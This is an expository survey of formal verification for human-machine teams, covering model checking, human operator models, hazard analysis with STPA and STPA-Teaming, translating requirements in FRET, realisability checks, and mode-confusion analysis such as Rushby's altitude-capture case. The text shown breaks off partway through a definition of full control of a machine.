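# Formal verification of human-machine teams: what each approach proves and what it adds to safety assurance

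## What does it mean to verify a human-machine team?

Formal verification of human-machine teams uses mathematical proof to show that people and machines working together meet a stated requirement, usually about safety. An analyst models the machine and what the person may do, states precisely what must always or never happen, and uses a computer to check that statement against both models together. The field grew out of computer science, where engineers were already proving properties of circuits and programs, and human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment. Most of the work so far concerns aviation.

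Accidents motivated much of this work. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) lists several to which the interaction between operator and automation contributed: the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the Three Mile Island disaster, and fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine. Such failures are hard to foresee because they come from unexpected interactions between parts, so a designer who inspects each part separately may find nothing wrong.

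### Teams in which the machine decides more

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, defines a human-machine team as one or more machine agents and one or more human agents who work "interdependently to achieve a collective goal". Members are interdependent if each works better with the other or cannot do the work without it. The machine also needs some freedom to act on its own. A pilot and an automated copilot that watches the sensors and proposes when to switch one off are probably a team in this sense, but a pilot and a pocket calculator are not.

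There is no sharp boundary between human-machine teamwork and ordinary interaction. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), by Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, two researchers independently identified teamwork requirements in standards and papers. They initially agreed on 87%, and one of their main disagreements was over where this boundary lies. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), by Chen, Yoon and colleagues, distinguishes interaction, collaboration, teaming and several other terms by how closely the parties work together and how independent the machine is. The label matters little for a proof, which depends on which actions each member can take and when.

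The other term to define is "increasingly autonomous". The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) uses it for systems along a spectrum that runs from the autopilots and remotely piloted aircraft of that time towards an aircraft that needs no pilot. Systems further along the spectrum perform more complex tasks, for longer, with substantially less human intervention.

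Moving a decision from a person to a machine can remove some chances for human error and create others. Neogi and colleagues describe an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for the outcome. Their example is an automatic hover mode, proposed after earlier studies found that electric vertical-takeoff aircraft can be hard to control in the transition from wing-borne to vertical lift. The mode might engage by itself below a certain groundspeed, or it might command the whole deceleration to a hover point. If the pilot remains responsible for a manoeuvre that the automation flies, the pilot's task changes from flying to monitoring, which can fail in different ways. The pilot has to watch the displays closely enough to notice a fault, with enough time and skill left to respond.

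A simulation at Pennsylvania State University, summarised by Neogi and colleagues, illustrates how monitoring can fail. The researchers modelled a day of cookie deliveries by small drones, with 30 missions and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a degraded battery that would leave it without enough energy to finish its flight. They varied how information was spread across the team and when monitoring took place. No form of monitoring detected the battery problem perfectly. When an agent's workload rose, monitoring happened too late to help, and a missed check usually has no visible consequence when everything else goes well. In some designs, monitoring may not help even when it works. For example, if the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails badly, it is unclear what a pilot could do.

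### States, properties and proofs

A formal model consists of states and transitions. A state is the value of every variable the analyst has chosen to include. A transition is a step the model permits from one state to another. Bolton and colleagues illustrate this with a light and two switches. Each switch is up or down, and the light is on when exactly one is up. That gives four states, and each flip of a switch is a transition.

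The requirement is written as a property in temporal logic, a notation for order and time. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives the standard operators, which are G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "in the next state" and U for "until". One widely used version puts another letter in front, A for "on every possible future" or E for "on at least one". AG ¬harm therefore means "whatever happens, harm never occurs". Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that "nothing bad happens". AF response means that a response is inevitable, while EF response means only that one is possible.

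Under the usual definition of "until" (U), the property "alarm U response" requires that the alarm keep sounding until the operator responds, and that the operator eventually does respond. The property is therefore partly a requirement on a person.

Model checking decides by search whether a property holds. For AG ¬harm, the simplest method goes as follows:

1. Start with the set that contains only the initial state.
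2. Add every state that a single transition can reach from the set.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
4. Look for a harmful state in the result.

A finite model has finitely many states, so the search must stop. If the search finds no harmful state, the property holds for every behaviour of the model, however long. If it finds one, the steps that led there form a counterexample, which an engineer can read as an account of how an accident could happen. Clarke remarks in the joint lecture that some people use model checking just for its counterexamples.

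For the branching logic above, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model times the length of the property. But the model can grow exponentially with the number of components, which is called the state explosion problem. A system of *n* components with *m* states each may have *m*ⁿ combined states, so ten components with ten states each can give ten billion. Listing states one by one works up to about a million. Compact symbolic representations raised the limit past 10²⁰ for some systems, and later refinements raised it past 10¹²⁰, largely by exploiting the regularity of circuits and protocols. The limits were much tighter for aircraft and cars, whose speeds, altitudes and distances vary continuously. In 2013 Bolton and colleagues put the practical maximum at about half a dozen continuous variables.

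Analysts therefore merge states and drop detail until the model is small enough to check. Clarke and colleagues present a theorem that establishes when this is legitimate. If the simplified model still permits everything the original could do, any "on every possible future" property that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original. But the simplified model may also permit behaviour that the original does not, so a counterexample found in it may be spurious and has to be checked against the original. The same asymmetry applies when analysts use a simplified model of a person.

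In theorem proving, the analyst derives the property from axioms, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This doesn't require visiting states, so in principle it avoids state explosion. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that theorem proving took great effort by highly trained experts and, because the expert steers the proof, was less likely to reveal unanticipated problems.

Proofs have since become much easier to produce. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving a whole lemma to a general coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, which writes the complete proof with no prescribed method. In an experiment in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), named after the proof assistant Isabelle, an AI agent drafted a mathematical development ready for automatic formalisation. The draft cost $70 and took two hours of computing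 and a day of human review, while the human-written counterpart took about five days. But making proofs easier to produce does not make their axioms more accurate. If an axiom states that the pilot responds within five seconds, the proof assistant accepts it without checking whether it is true, whether a human or an AI wrote the proof.

### What a proof covers that a test does not

Tests and simulations examine particular runs of a system, while a formal analysis yields a guarantee for everything its model includes. Wang and Pinto (2023) draw this contrast between simulation and formal analysis in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*. They cite a prediction that a self-driving car would need billions of miles of realistic driving before anyone could have confidence in its safety statistics. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Formal Specification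 and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot supply enough evidence to certify autonomous robots.

Simulation scales better than formal verification, and its models tend to contain more detail. Analysts usually have to choose between verifying all the behaviours of a coarse model and simulating some of the behaviours of a finer one, which is why Bolton and colleagues expect the methods to work best in combination.

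Every proof also depends on its model, and if the model is wrong, the analysis can report faults that the real system does not have or miss faults that it does. Sifakis, in the lecture with Clarke and Emerson, notes that engineers can generate exact models of hardware fairly easily, that software is harder to model, and that in 2009 nobody knew how to build equally faithful models of the two combined. People are even harder to model. Wang and Pinto observe that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, and can model its surroundings from knowledge of the application. A model of the operator, however, has to account for neurological, psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally.

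### An alarm that sounds twice

An invented example shows how much depends on that last model. Suppose a machine sounds an alarm exactly twice during an operation, and the operator either responds to each alarm or misses it. Missing one does no damage, but missing both leads to harm.

The state consists of the number of alarms that have sounded and the number of those the operator has missed. The team starts at (0,0). After the first alarm it is at (1,0) or (1,1), and after the second at (2,0), (2,1) or (2,2). Of these six states, only (2,2) is harmful. The requirement is AG ¬harm. The table gives the result for four descriptions of the operator, all with the same machine.

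| What the operator may do | States the team can reach | "Harm never occurs" |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | All six | Fails |
| Always respond | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | Holds |
| Omit at most one response | All except (2,2) | Holds |
| Omit at most two responses | All six | Fails |

In both failing cases, the counterexample is the path (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), in which the alarm sounds twice and nobody responds either time.

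All four verdicts are mathematically correct, and they differ only because the human model differs. An engineer who reports a proof that harm never occurs may be telling the truth but leaving out the most important part, which is that the proof assumes no operator will ever miss both alarms. Because that assumption is about people, observing operators might support it, but searching the six states more thoroughly cannot.

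Simulating the same system could easily fail to reveal the harm. If an operator misses each of the two alarms one time in a hundred, independently, harm follows in one operation out of ten thousand, and a thousand simulated operations have about a 90% chance of showing none. A model checker that doesn't restrict the operator's behavior finds the double miss immediately, but its result doesn't show how rare that is. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since whatever made the operator miss the first alarm may well still be present for the second.

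The unrestricted operator is a simplification in the sense of the theorem above, because it permits everything any real operator could do with the available actions. If the property held for this operator, it would hold for every operator, trained or not. Its failure here doesn't show whether it would fail with a real operator. Perhaps no trained person would ignore two alarms, or perhaps a tired one would. One solution is to make the machine shut itself down safely after the first missed alarm. No operator behaviour could then reach (2,2), and the proof would depend on the shutdown mechanism instead of the operator's attention.

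Real studies set limits similar to the table's limit on omissions. Bolton and colleagues describe methods that automatically insert human errors into a task model, up to a maximum set by the analyst. Allowing more errors can make the model harder to check, so the maximum may reflect the available computing power as much as what operators actually do.

### Five kinds of human model

Most human models in the literature fall into one of five kinds, although some combine two or more.

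- An unrestricted model lets the operator take any available action at any time, so a proof covers the worst case.
- A procedure-following model allows only the actions that training or a checklist prescribes, often as a hierarchy of activities that break down into single actions.
- An error-prone model starts from the procedure and adds departures from it, such as omitting an action, repeating it or performing it too early.
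- A cognitive model derives the operator's actions from what he or she perceives, knows and wants, so that errors can arise without the analyst inserting them.
- A probabilistic model attaches probabilities to the operator's actions and yields the chance of harm in place of a yes or no.

Robotics researchers make similar distinctions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) surveys methods that compute robot controllers from specifications. It finds that researchers model people as adversaries for worst-case design, as collaborators who share control, or as agents whose behaviour is uncertain.

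When a model permits more human behaviour, a proof covers more real people, but it also fails more often because of behaviour that nobody would show. A restrictive model makes proofs easier to obtain, but a single real departure from the procedure takes the team outside what the proof covers. Restrictive models also leave out useful departures, such as pilots safely handling a malfunction that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction.

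### From interfaces to whole teams

Early studies checked the interface alone. Campos and Harrison, for example, proved that a user of a medical syringe pump could get from any of its interface's 54 states to any other. Researchers then compared the machine with a model of what the operator believes about it, to look for mode confusion, in which the operator believes the machine is in a different mode from its actual one. Others added models of tasks and of cognition, which let them check whether the whole system could reach an accident, not only whether its interface had a suspicious feature. The landmark review of this period, by Bolton and colleagues (2013), organises the work along these lines. Ten years later Wang and Pinto produced the second landmark, with future aircraft in mind. They covered simulation models as well as formal ones, included states that can't be observed directly,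 such as workload, trust and boredom, and found that the formal models still mostly did not account for uncertainty. In robotics more widely, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, report a noticeable increase in probabilistic verification and in the synthesis of controllers from specifications.

Researchers have begun to model and specify whole teams. Between 2021 and 2023 a NASA-funded project led by Collins Aerospace modelled a pilot and an autonomous copilot together, using contracts that state what each component assumes and guarantees. By 2026 researchers were also working on the step before any proof, writing down what a team must do. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 teamwork requirements from 14 sources and sorted them into categories. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) takes 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that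 helps people dress and turns them into 117 distinct statements precise enough for a verification tool to read.

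## What must a safe team be required to do?

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. In the alarm example, the only requirement was that harm never occurs, with harm defined as the operator missing both alarms. The proof would still hold if the machine sounded both alarms for no reason or if the operator had no way to switch the machine off.

Somebody has to decide what a team must do before anyone can verify that the team does it. Engineers take some requirements from certification rules and some from crew resource management, the practices airline crews use to share work and check each other. For a new kind of team, they can also sort through requirements written for other teams or work backwards from possible harms.

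### Requirements that others have written

Mavridou and colleagues took their 361 teamwork requirements from 14 sources, selected from 72 candidates. The sources include standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization. They started with the categories of a NASA standard and revised them until every requirement fit a category. This produced six broad categories, divided into 21 subcategories. They then tried the categories on a second set of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields ranging from aviation to social robots.

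| Category | First set | Second set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | 70 | The robot notifies the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. |
| Control and coordination | 59 | 62 | After a failure, the robot resumes only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. |
| Communication and decision support | 100 | 131 | A decision aid alerts the operator to problems that it cannot handle. |
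| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | 60 | Past its safety threshold, the robot takes protective action or asks the operator to take over. |
| Team performance monitoring | 9 | 21 | The machine monitors the actions and performance of its human teammates. |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | 104 | Automation gives the most help when the user's workload is highest. |

Two researchers could place 412 of the 448 requirements (92%) in one of the 21 subcategories. The other 36 fitted one of the six broad categories but none of its subcategories. For example, six of the 36 concerned monitoring the robot's own performance, a subject missing from the first set. The 92% is more informative than the fact that every requirement fitted a broad category, because categories this broad could probably hold almost any requirement.

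The rare subjects matter more for safety than the common ones. The second set contained one requirement about recovering from a failure, three about starting or restarting the system, four about overriding it or shutting it down, and none about a decision aid's limits. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a real gap in how people specify teams. Four requirements can come from at most four sources, so at least 15 of the 19 sources had none about override or shutdown. This is better evidence of a gap than the raw count, because a specification may need only one good requirement for an emergency stop. However, nine of the 19 sources were research papers from a single conference series, and they may not have been meant as complete specifications.

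The five specialists interviewed also noticed that most requirements assume information flows from robot to human and control from human to robot. They pointed out that a robot sometimes has to guide a person or even temporarily take precedence, for instance under time pressure. They also wanted requirements to allow for people whose attention varies, instead of assuming that everyone consistently complies.

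Some of these requirements suit formal verification much better than others. A model can include both a mode change and a notification, so a model checker can decide whether the notification always follows the change. Another requirement is that users get "an adequate understanding" of how the automation works. No variable in a model of the machine represents this understanding, and only a study with users could show whether a design achieves it.

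### Working backwards from harm

Existing requirements mostly reflect problems that somebody has already thought of. Hazard analysis starts from harm instead. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that engineers developed the traditional methods to predict accidents in which a single component fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, also covers accidents in which the components all work correctly but interact unsafely. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

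STPA treats a system as a structure of controllers. A controller may be a person or a program. It sends control actions to the process below it, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using its own model of that process. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the four steps of the analysis:

1. Define its purpose, including the losses to prevent.
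2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify the control actions that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

In step 3, the analyst asks four questions about each control action. What if the controller doesn't provide it? What if the controller does? What if it comes too early, too late or out of order? What if it lasts too long or stops too soon?

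*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which an operator supervises a fleet of drones. An automated fleet controller proposes courses of action and the operator approves them. One unsafe control action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. This can happen if the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. The problem comes from the combination of prompt updates and careful review, even though nothing has broken. A sensible requirement would be that each proposal stay unchanged long enough for the operator to review it.

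### Hazards that take two controllers

Checking control actions one at a time works less well when two controllers share a job. Suppose a pilot and an automated copilot can both command a climb, and there is high ground ahead. Either can safely omit the command if the other gives it, but the omission is fatal if each is waiting for the other.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents STPA-Teaming, which extends the method to such cases by listing combinations of control actions across the team. Two controllers and two actions make four controller-action pairs. Each pair either happens or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and for each one the analyst asks whether some context would make it hazardous. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight more cases to cover timing, such as one controller starting an action before the other ends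 one. With three controllers and three actions, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations even without timing. To keep the list manageable, an algorithm starts with more abstract combinations and then refines them. It also automates part of the search.

The analyst must then explain how each unsafe combination could arise, using the method's nine "collaborative dynamics". The controllers may or may not share the same picture of the situation (cognitive alignment). They may coordinate as peers (lateral coordination), or each may supply part of the control the process needs (mutually closing control loops). Both may have authority over the same action (shared authority), one may hand authority to the other (transfer of authority), or the division of authority may change during the operation (dynamic authority). The chain of command, the team's membership and the links between members can also change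 (dynamic hierarchy, dynamic membership and dynamic connectivity). In the high-ground example, shared authority without a rule about who acts first could leave both waiting. So could poor cognitive alignment, if the pilot wrongly believes that the copilot has detected the terrain.

To see whether real designs have these dynamics, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, in systems that included collision avoidance, drone light shows and crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones. All nine dynamics occurred, and systems not yet in service had more of them, on average, than those already flying. The researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent all systems, and Neogi and colleagues add that most of it came from the literature on teaming, where complicated teamwork is to be expected. A dynamic is also easier to include in a concept than in an aircraft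 that has to fly. Still, the comparison suggests that designers want forms of teamwork with which the industry has little operating experience.

There is some evidence that STPA-Teaming finds more than ordinary STPA. Kopeikin applied it to a crewed aircraft teamed with uncrewed ones and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. However, Kopeikin also developed the method, and a second analysis of a system often finds something new whatever the method. A stronger test would give the same system to separate groups of analysts, some using STPA and some using STPA-Teaming. Bishop's thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), applies both methods to a system that was still an early concept, so the findings could shape the design. It traces possible losses of communication to flaws in coordination between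 controllers as well as to failed components.

### From a hazard to a formula

A hazard analysis yields requirements in English, which must be translated into formulas for a model checker. *Plenty to FRET About* describes this translation for a robot that helps people dress. The analysts who wrote the original requirements had looked for human errors at each stage of dressing. For the robot, they had used SHARD, a method for considering what would happen if each behaviour were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) reports that the hazard analysis for such a robot relied on simplified scenarios. The researchers therefore ran trials in which people dressed other people, and used the results to refine the requirements.

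The translation used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), in which engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a sentence in FRETISH has up to five fields besides the word "shall": a scope, a condition, a component, a timing and a response. Only the component and the response are compulsory. A newer optional field holds a probability. FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic automatically, as in this requirement for the dressing robot:

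| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | If the robot loses track of the user, it must stop moving. |
| FRETISH | Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped |
| Temporal logic | G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped) |

The formula in the last row uses shortened names and is written in linear temporal logic. A formula in this logic describes a single run of the system, and the system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The part in the large brackets covers the ordinary case, requiring the robot to be stationary in any step where it has lost track of the user but had not in the step before. The part at the end covers a robot that has already lost track of the user when the run begins. "Immediately" means in the same step of the model, which doesn't guarantee that a real robot arm stops without delay.

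This formula is weaker than the English suggests. It requires the robot to be still at the step when tracking is lost, but not afterwards. A robot that paused for one step and then moved on while tracking was still lost would satisfy it, though another requirement may forbid this. With "whenever" in place of "upon", the formula would become G(lost → stopped), which requires the robot to stay still for as long as tracking is lost. The difference is easy to miss in conversation, but a verification tool checks only the formula it is given.

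Vague words are a more obvious difficulty. One requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which the researchers changed to within 30 seconds. Elsewhere, "timely" became within five steps of the model. Another requirement was that the robot detect potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from an expert's experience running dressing experiments in the laboratory.

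That is a reasonable way to get a first estimate, but engineers should check the numbers as carefully as the proofs that use them. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten satisfies the accuracy requirement. If the misses are independent, the robot has about a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten potential collisions. This may be acceptable if the arm moves gently and stops on contact, but otherwise it is alarming. Thirty seconds is also a long time for someone whose arm is twisted in a sleeve. FRET requires engineers to choose a number, but it can't determine the right one, as *Plenty to FRET About* acknowledges.

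The 146 English requirements became 117 distinct formal ones because some of them imposed the same behaviour. For example, a requirement about a user who blocks the robot's path had to be split into three. One of the three, that the robot pause and remind the user to keep still, exactly matched a requirement from a different hazard. The researchers recorded both origins so that anyone changing the formula later can see which hazards it addresses. Another match was misleading. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while talking, and another was that it stop talking when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers how the robot responds to speech it has detected but not whether it listens for speech.

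Of the 117 requirements derived from hazards, 82 specify either an immediate response or the order of two events. Only one concerns monitoring the team's performance, which was also the rarest subject in the taxonomy. However, the two studies share some researchers, and the hazard-based one covers a single robot. The translation took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert on dressing.

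### Can any robot meet all the requirements?

A set of requirements can be impossible to satisfy even if each one is sensible. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) describes a check for this called realisability. A set of requirements is realisable if some implementation could always comply with all of them, whatever its environment does.

Realisability is a stronger condition than consistency. Suppose a robot must stay still whenever it has lost track of the user, and must move whenever the user asks it to. These requirements are consistent, because both can hold in a run where the user never asks the robot to move while it has lost track of them. But they aren't realisable, because the user might ask at such a time, and the robot can't both move and stay still. In this check the user is part of the environment and can do anything that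 the robot's inputs can represent, much like the unrestricted operator in the alarm example.

When the researchers checked the dressing requirements, they found that four of the six categories contained sets of requirements that no robot could satisfy from the first step. They concluded that the requirements lacked assumptions about the robot's starting state. Starting and restarting were also among the rarest subjects in the taxonomy's second set, so the omission is less likely to be peculiar to one project.

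The check also found a direct conflict between requirements. One required the robot to immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Two others, for incomplete speech and loud background noise, required it to use more than one channel of communication before confirming. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot can't meet both requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* proposes that the robot also use more than one channel before confirming ambiguous or risky commands. The researchers repeated the check with this change but don't report the result, so it is unclear whether the change resolved the conflict.

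No other conflicts were reported, but this is only weak evidence that there are none. In the safety category, the checking tool crashed on one group of requirements and ran out of time on two more. The tool also ignores probabilities, so it treats a response required "with probability at least 0.9" as always required. The researchers checked each category separately, so the check could miss a contradiction between a safety requirement and a communication requirement. For example, the hazard behind the immediate confirmation had led to three requirements in three categories, and no check covered all three together.

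### Scenarios that nobody modelled

A realisable set of requirements can still omit one that is important for safety, and a correct model can omit the situation where that requirement would apply. A research group at Iowa State University, led by Cody Fleming, set out to address this. As Neogi and colleagues describe it, the group started from a gap in model-based safety analysis, which checks whether a design deals adequately with the dangerous scenarios in its model. If the model omits a scenario, the proof doesn't cover it, and the positive result can't be trusted as evidence of safety.

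The alarm example has this weakness. Making the machine shut itself down after the first missed alarm removed the harmful state, whatever the operator did. But the model contained no state in which something went wrong and the alarm stayed silent. In that case there would be no alarm to miss, so the shutdown would never start, and harm could follow even though the proof of safety was correct.

The group's method, STPA+, looks for such omissions before verification begins. Like STPA, it treats the system as a control structure. It includes separate methods for three sources of missing scenarios: wrongly defined safety constraints, process models with the wrong limits, and inadequately designed controllers. STPA+ complements a proof because it is intended to make the design model complete enough to be worth verifying.

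No method of this kind can show that its list of scenarios is complete, because there is no full list to compare it with. Neogi and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a way to guarantee that new forms of human-machine teaming won't bring unpleasant surprises. An unrestricted human model reduces the problem because the analyst doesn't have to foresee the order in which a person will act or what they will leave out. But it covers only the actions that the analyst listed, so a model without a circuit breaker can't show what happens when the operator pulls one.

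## Will the operator know what the automation is doing?

Analysts can check some of the teamwork requirements in the previous section, such as notifying the operator of a mode change, without describing how the operator carries out a task. The simplest methods need only a model of the machine and its interface, while others also model what the operator believes.

### Properties of the interface

As Bolton and colleagues describe, Campos and Harrison sorted the properties that analysts check on interfaces into four groups:

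- Reachability: the user can get from one state of the interface to another.
- Visibility: an action eventually produces feedback that the user can see.
- Task support: the interface lets the user reach a particular goal.
- Reliability: the interface behaves in ways that support safe use, such as responding consistently.

The syringe pump mentioned earlier is the Graseby 9500, which injects drugs over hours or days after a nurse or anaesthetist has set it up. Campos and Harrison, in *Interaction Engineering Using the IVY Tool*, model it with 54 interface states and 11 actions. The user performs nine of the actions, and the other two, a lock and a timeout, happen inside the pump. To establish reachability, they checked one formula for each pair of states X and Y:

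AG (state = X → EF state = Y)

The formula held for all 2,862 ordered pairs of different states. But EF requires only that a path exist. The path may be long or depend on the timeout, and the formula holds even if the user doesn't know the path. For example, a nurse might not know that pressing Stop during an infusion takes the pump to "On", while pressing it during a bolus, a single dose given at once, takes it to "Infusion suspended", and a second press is needed to reach "On".

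A visibility property found a fault in another infusion pump. Three different messages on the top line of its display meant that it was delivering medication. The analysts checked that one of these messages appeared exactly when the pump was infusing:

AG (infusing ↔ top line shows a delivery message)

This property did not hold. In the counterexample, the user pressed a function key during an infusion and another message replaced the top line, so the display no longer showed that the drug was flowing.

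Leveson and colleagues listed features that tend to cause mode confusion, including mode changes that the operator didn't command, actions with unintended side effects, inconsistent behaviour and missing feedback. Another group showed that a model checker and a theorem prover could find every feature on the list in a simplified model of an aircraft's flight guidance system.

Finding such a feature doesn't show that anyone will be confused. Campos and Harrison write that a counterexample may reveal a genuine problem, a flaw in the model or a sequence that no user would plausibly follow, so a usability expert has to judge it. Raw counts can also mislead. Byrnes and Sturton analysed a driving specification in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (2019) and found 52 transitions that broke at least one property about showing the driver the system's internal state.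 They also found 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one behaviour, but these came from only three ambiguities.

Existing documents can guide both the model and the choice of properties to check, as two space projects show. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues built their model of a system's displays from its operations manual. In *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations*, Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues (2014) studied the life-support system of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, where some procedures had failed in operation. The anomaly records suggested that operators might be applying procedures while the automation was in the wrong internal mode, so the researchers chose two questions from a standard list of 38: whether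 the operator is informed of the automation's states, and whether the operator is informed when those states change. The paper describes the plan and the first modelling steps but reports no results.

### The altitude-capture case

Detecting mode confusion directly requires a model of the operator's beliefs as well as a model of the machine. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) represents the operator's mental model as a small state machine, runs it alongside a model of the automation, and searches every sequence of events for a mismatch between the two.

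Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set this altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops the climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched the autopilot to a different climb mode. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter its levelling-off mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the climb rate, and the autopilot returned to an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

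Rushby's model leaves out heights and speeds. It records the autopilot's current mode, whether capture is armed and whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In the pilot's mental model, capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. The levelling-off mode doesn't appear there at all. The requirement is that the pilot's belief always be correct:

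AG (pilot expects capture ↔ (capture armed ∨ levelling off))

The search found this violation in about a quarter of a second:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

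In the third row, the pilot's ignorance of the levelling-off mode is harmless because the aircraft will still level off where the pilot expects. It becomes dangerous only in the fourth row. A mental model can safely leave out a great deal, and the search is meant to find the omissions that are dangerous.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and suggested keeping capture armed until the autopilot starts to hold the altitude. Rushby tried their repair, and the search found a new disagreement. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, but the pilot would still expect capture. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found a third disagreement, in which pressing the capture button during levelling-off disarmed capture but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot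 ignore the button at that stage, and the search covered all seven reachable states and reported no error.

That last result needs care because, when the autopilot ignores the button, Rushby's model also leaves the pilot's belief unchanged. This amounts to assuming that the pilot realises the press did nothing.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture is armed can become wrong at any moment, and this produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and a rule that the pilot reads the light before every action. With these additions, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. So the design will not cause surprises of this kind for a pilot who never forgets or who always checks the light before acting.

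Real pilots may do neither. In the model, the pilot also reads the light and acts on it in the same instant. In the simulator, the display did change when the autopilot disarmed capture, but the captain adjusted the climb rate only a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have read the display and responded.

Rushby presents the method as a way to find bad designs, not to prove good ones safe, and doesn't claim that the model matches the real autopilot. A plausible mental model is enough for finding faults, because a trace like the one above is worth investigating even if only some pilots think that way. A search that finds nothing shows only that this display and this mental model are enough to predict the modelled mode changes. It doesn't show that any pilot has that mental model or looks at the display.

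### What the operator needs to know

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann applied similar comparisons to an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system. They combined descriptions of the machine, the user's model of it, and the interface through which the user follows and controls it. One of their examples is the semi-automatic gearbox of a large vehicle, which *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) also uses. The gearbox has three levels (low, medium and high) and eight internal states. The driver moves between levels with a lever, and the gearbox changes gear within a level by itself.

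Pushing the lever up from low leads to medium if the gearbox is in the first or second low gear, and to high if it is in the third. A driver might well think of the gearbox as having three states, but that model cannot predict which of these will happen. The driver also has to keep track of the gear within the low level, by listening to the engine or looking at an indicator. The smallest adequate mental model therefore has five states, three of them for the low level. If the driver could not hear or see the gear changes, no mental model would be adequate, because the gearbox would respond differently to the lever in two situations that look identical to the driver. Training could not fix that, so the interface or the gearbox would have to change.

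Combéfis and Pecheur turn this idea into a general definition. They divide the machine's actions into commands, which the operator gives, observations, which the machine produces and the operator notices, and internal actions, which the operator can't detect. A mental model allows *full control* of the machine if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and observations that both models permit. Let *m* be a state the machine may then be in, and *u* the corresponding state of the mental model. The conditions are:

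- commands(*m*) = commands(*u*)
- observations(*m*) ⊆ observations(*u*)

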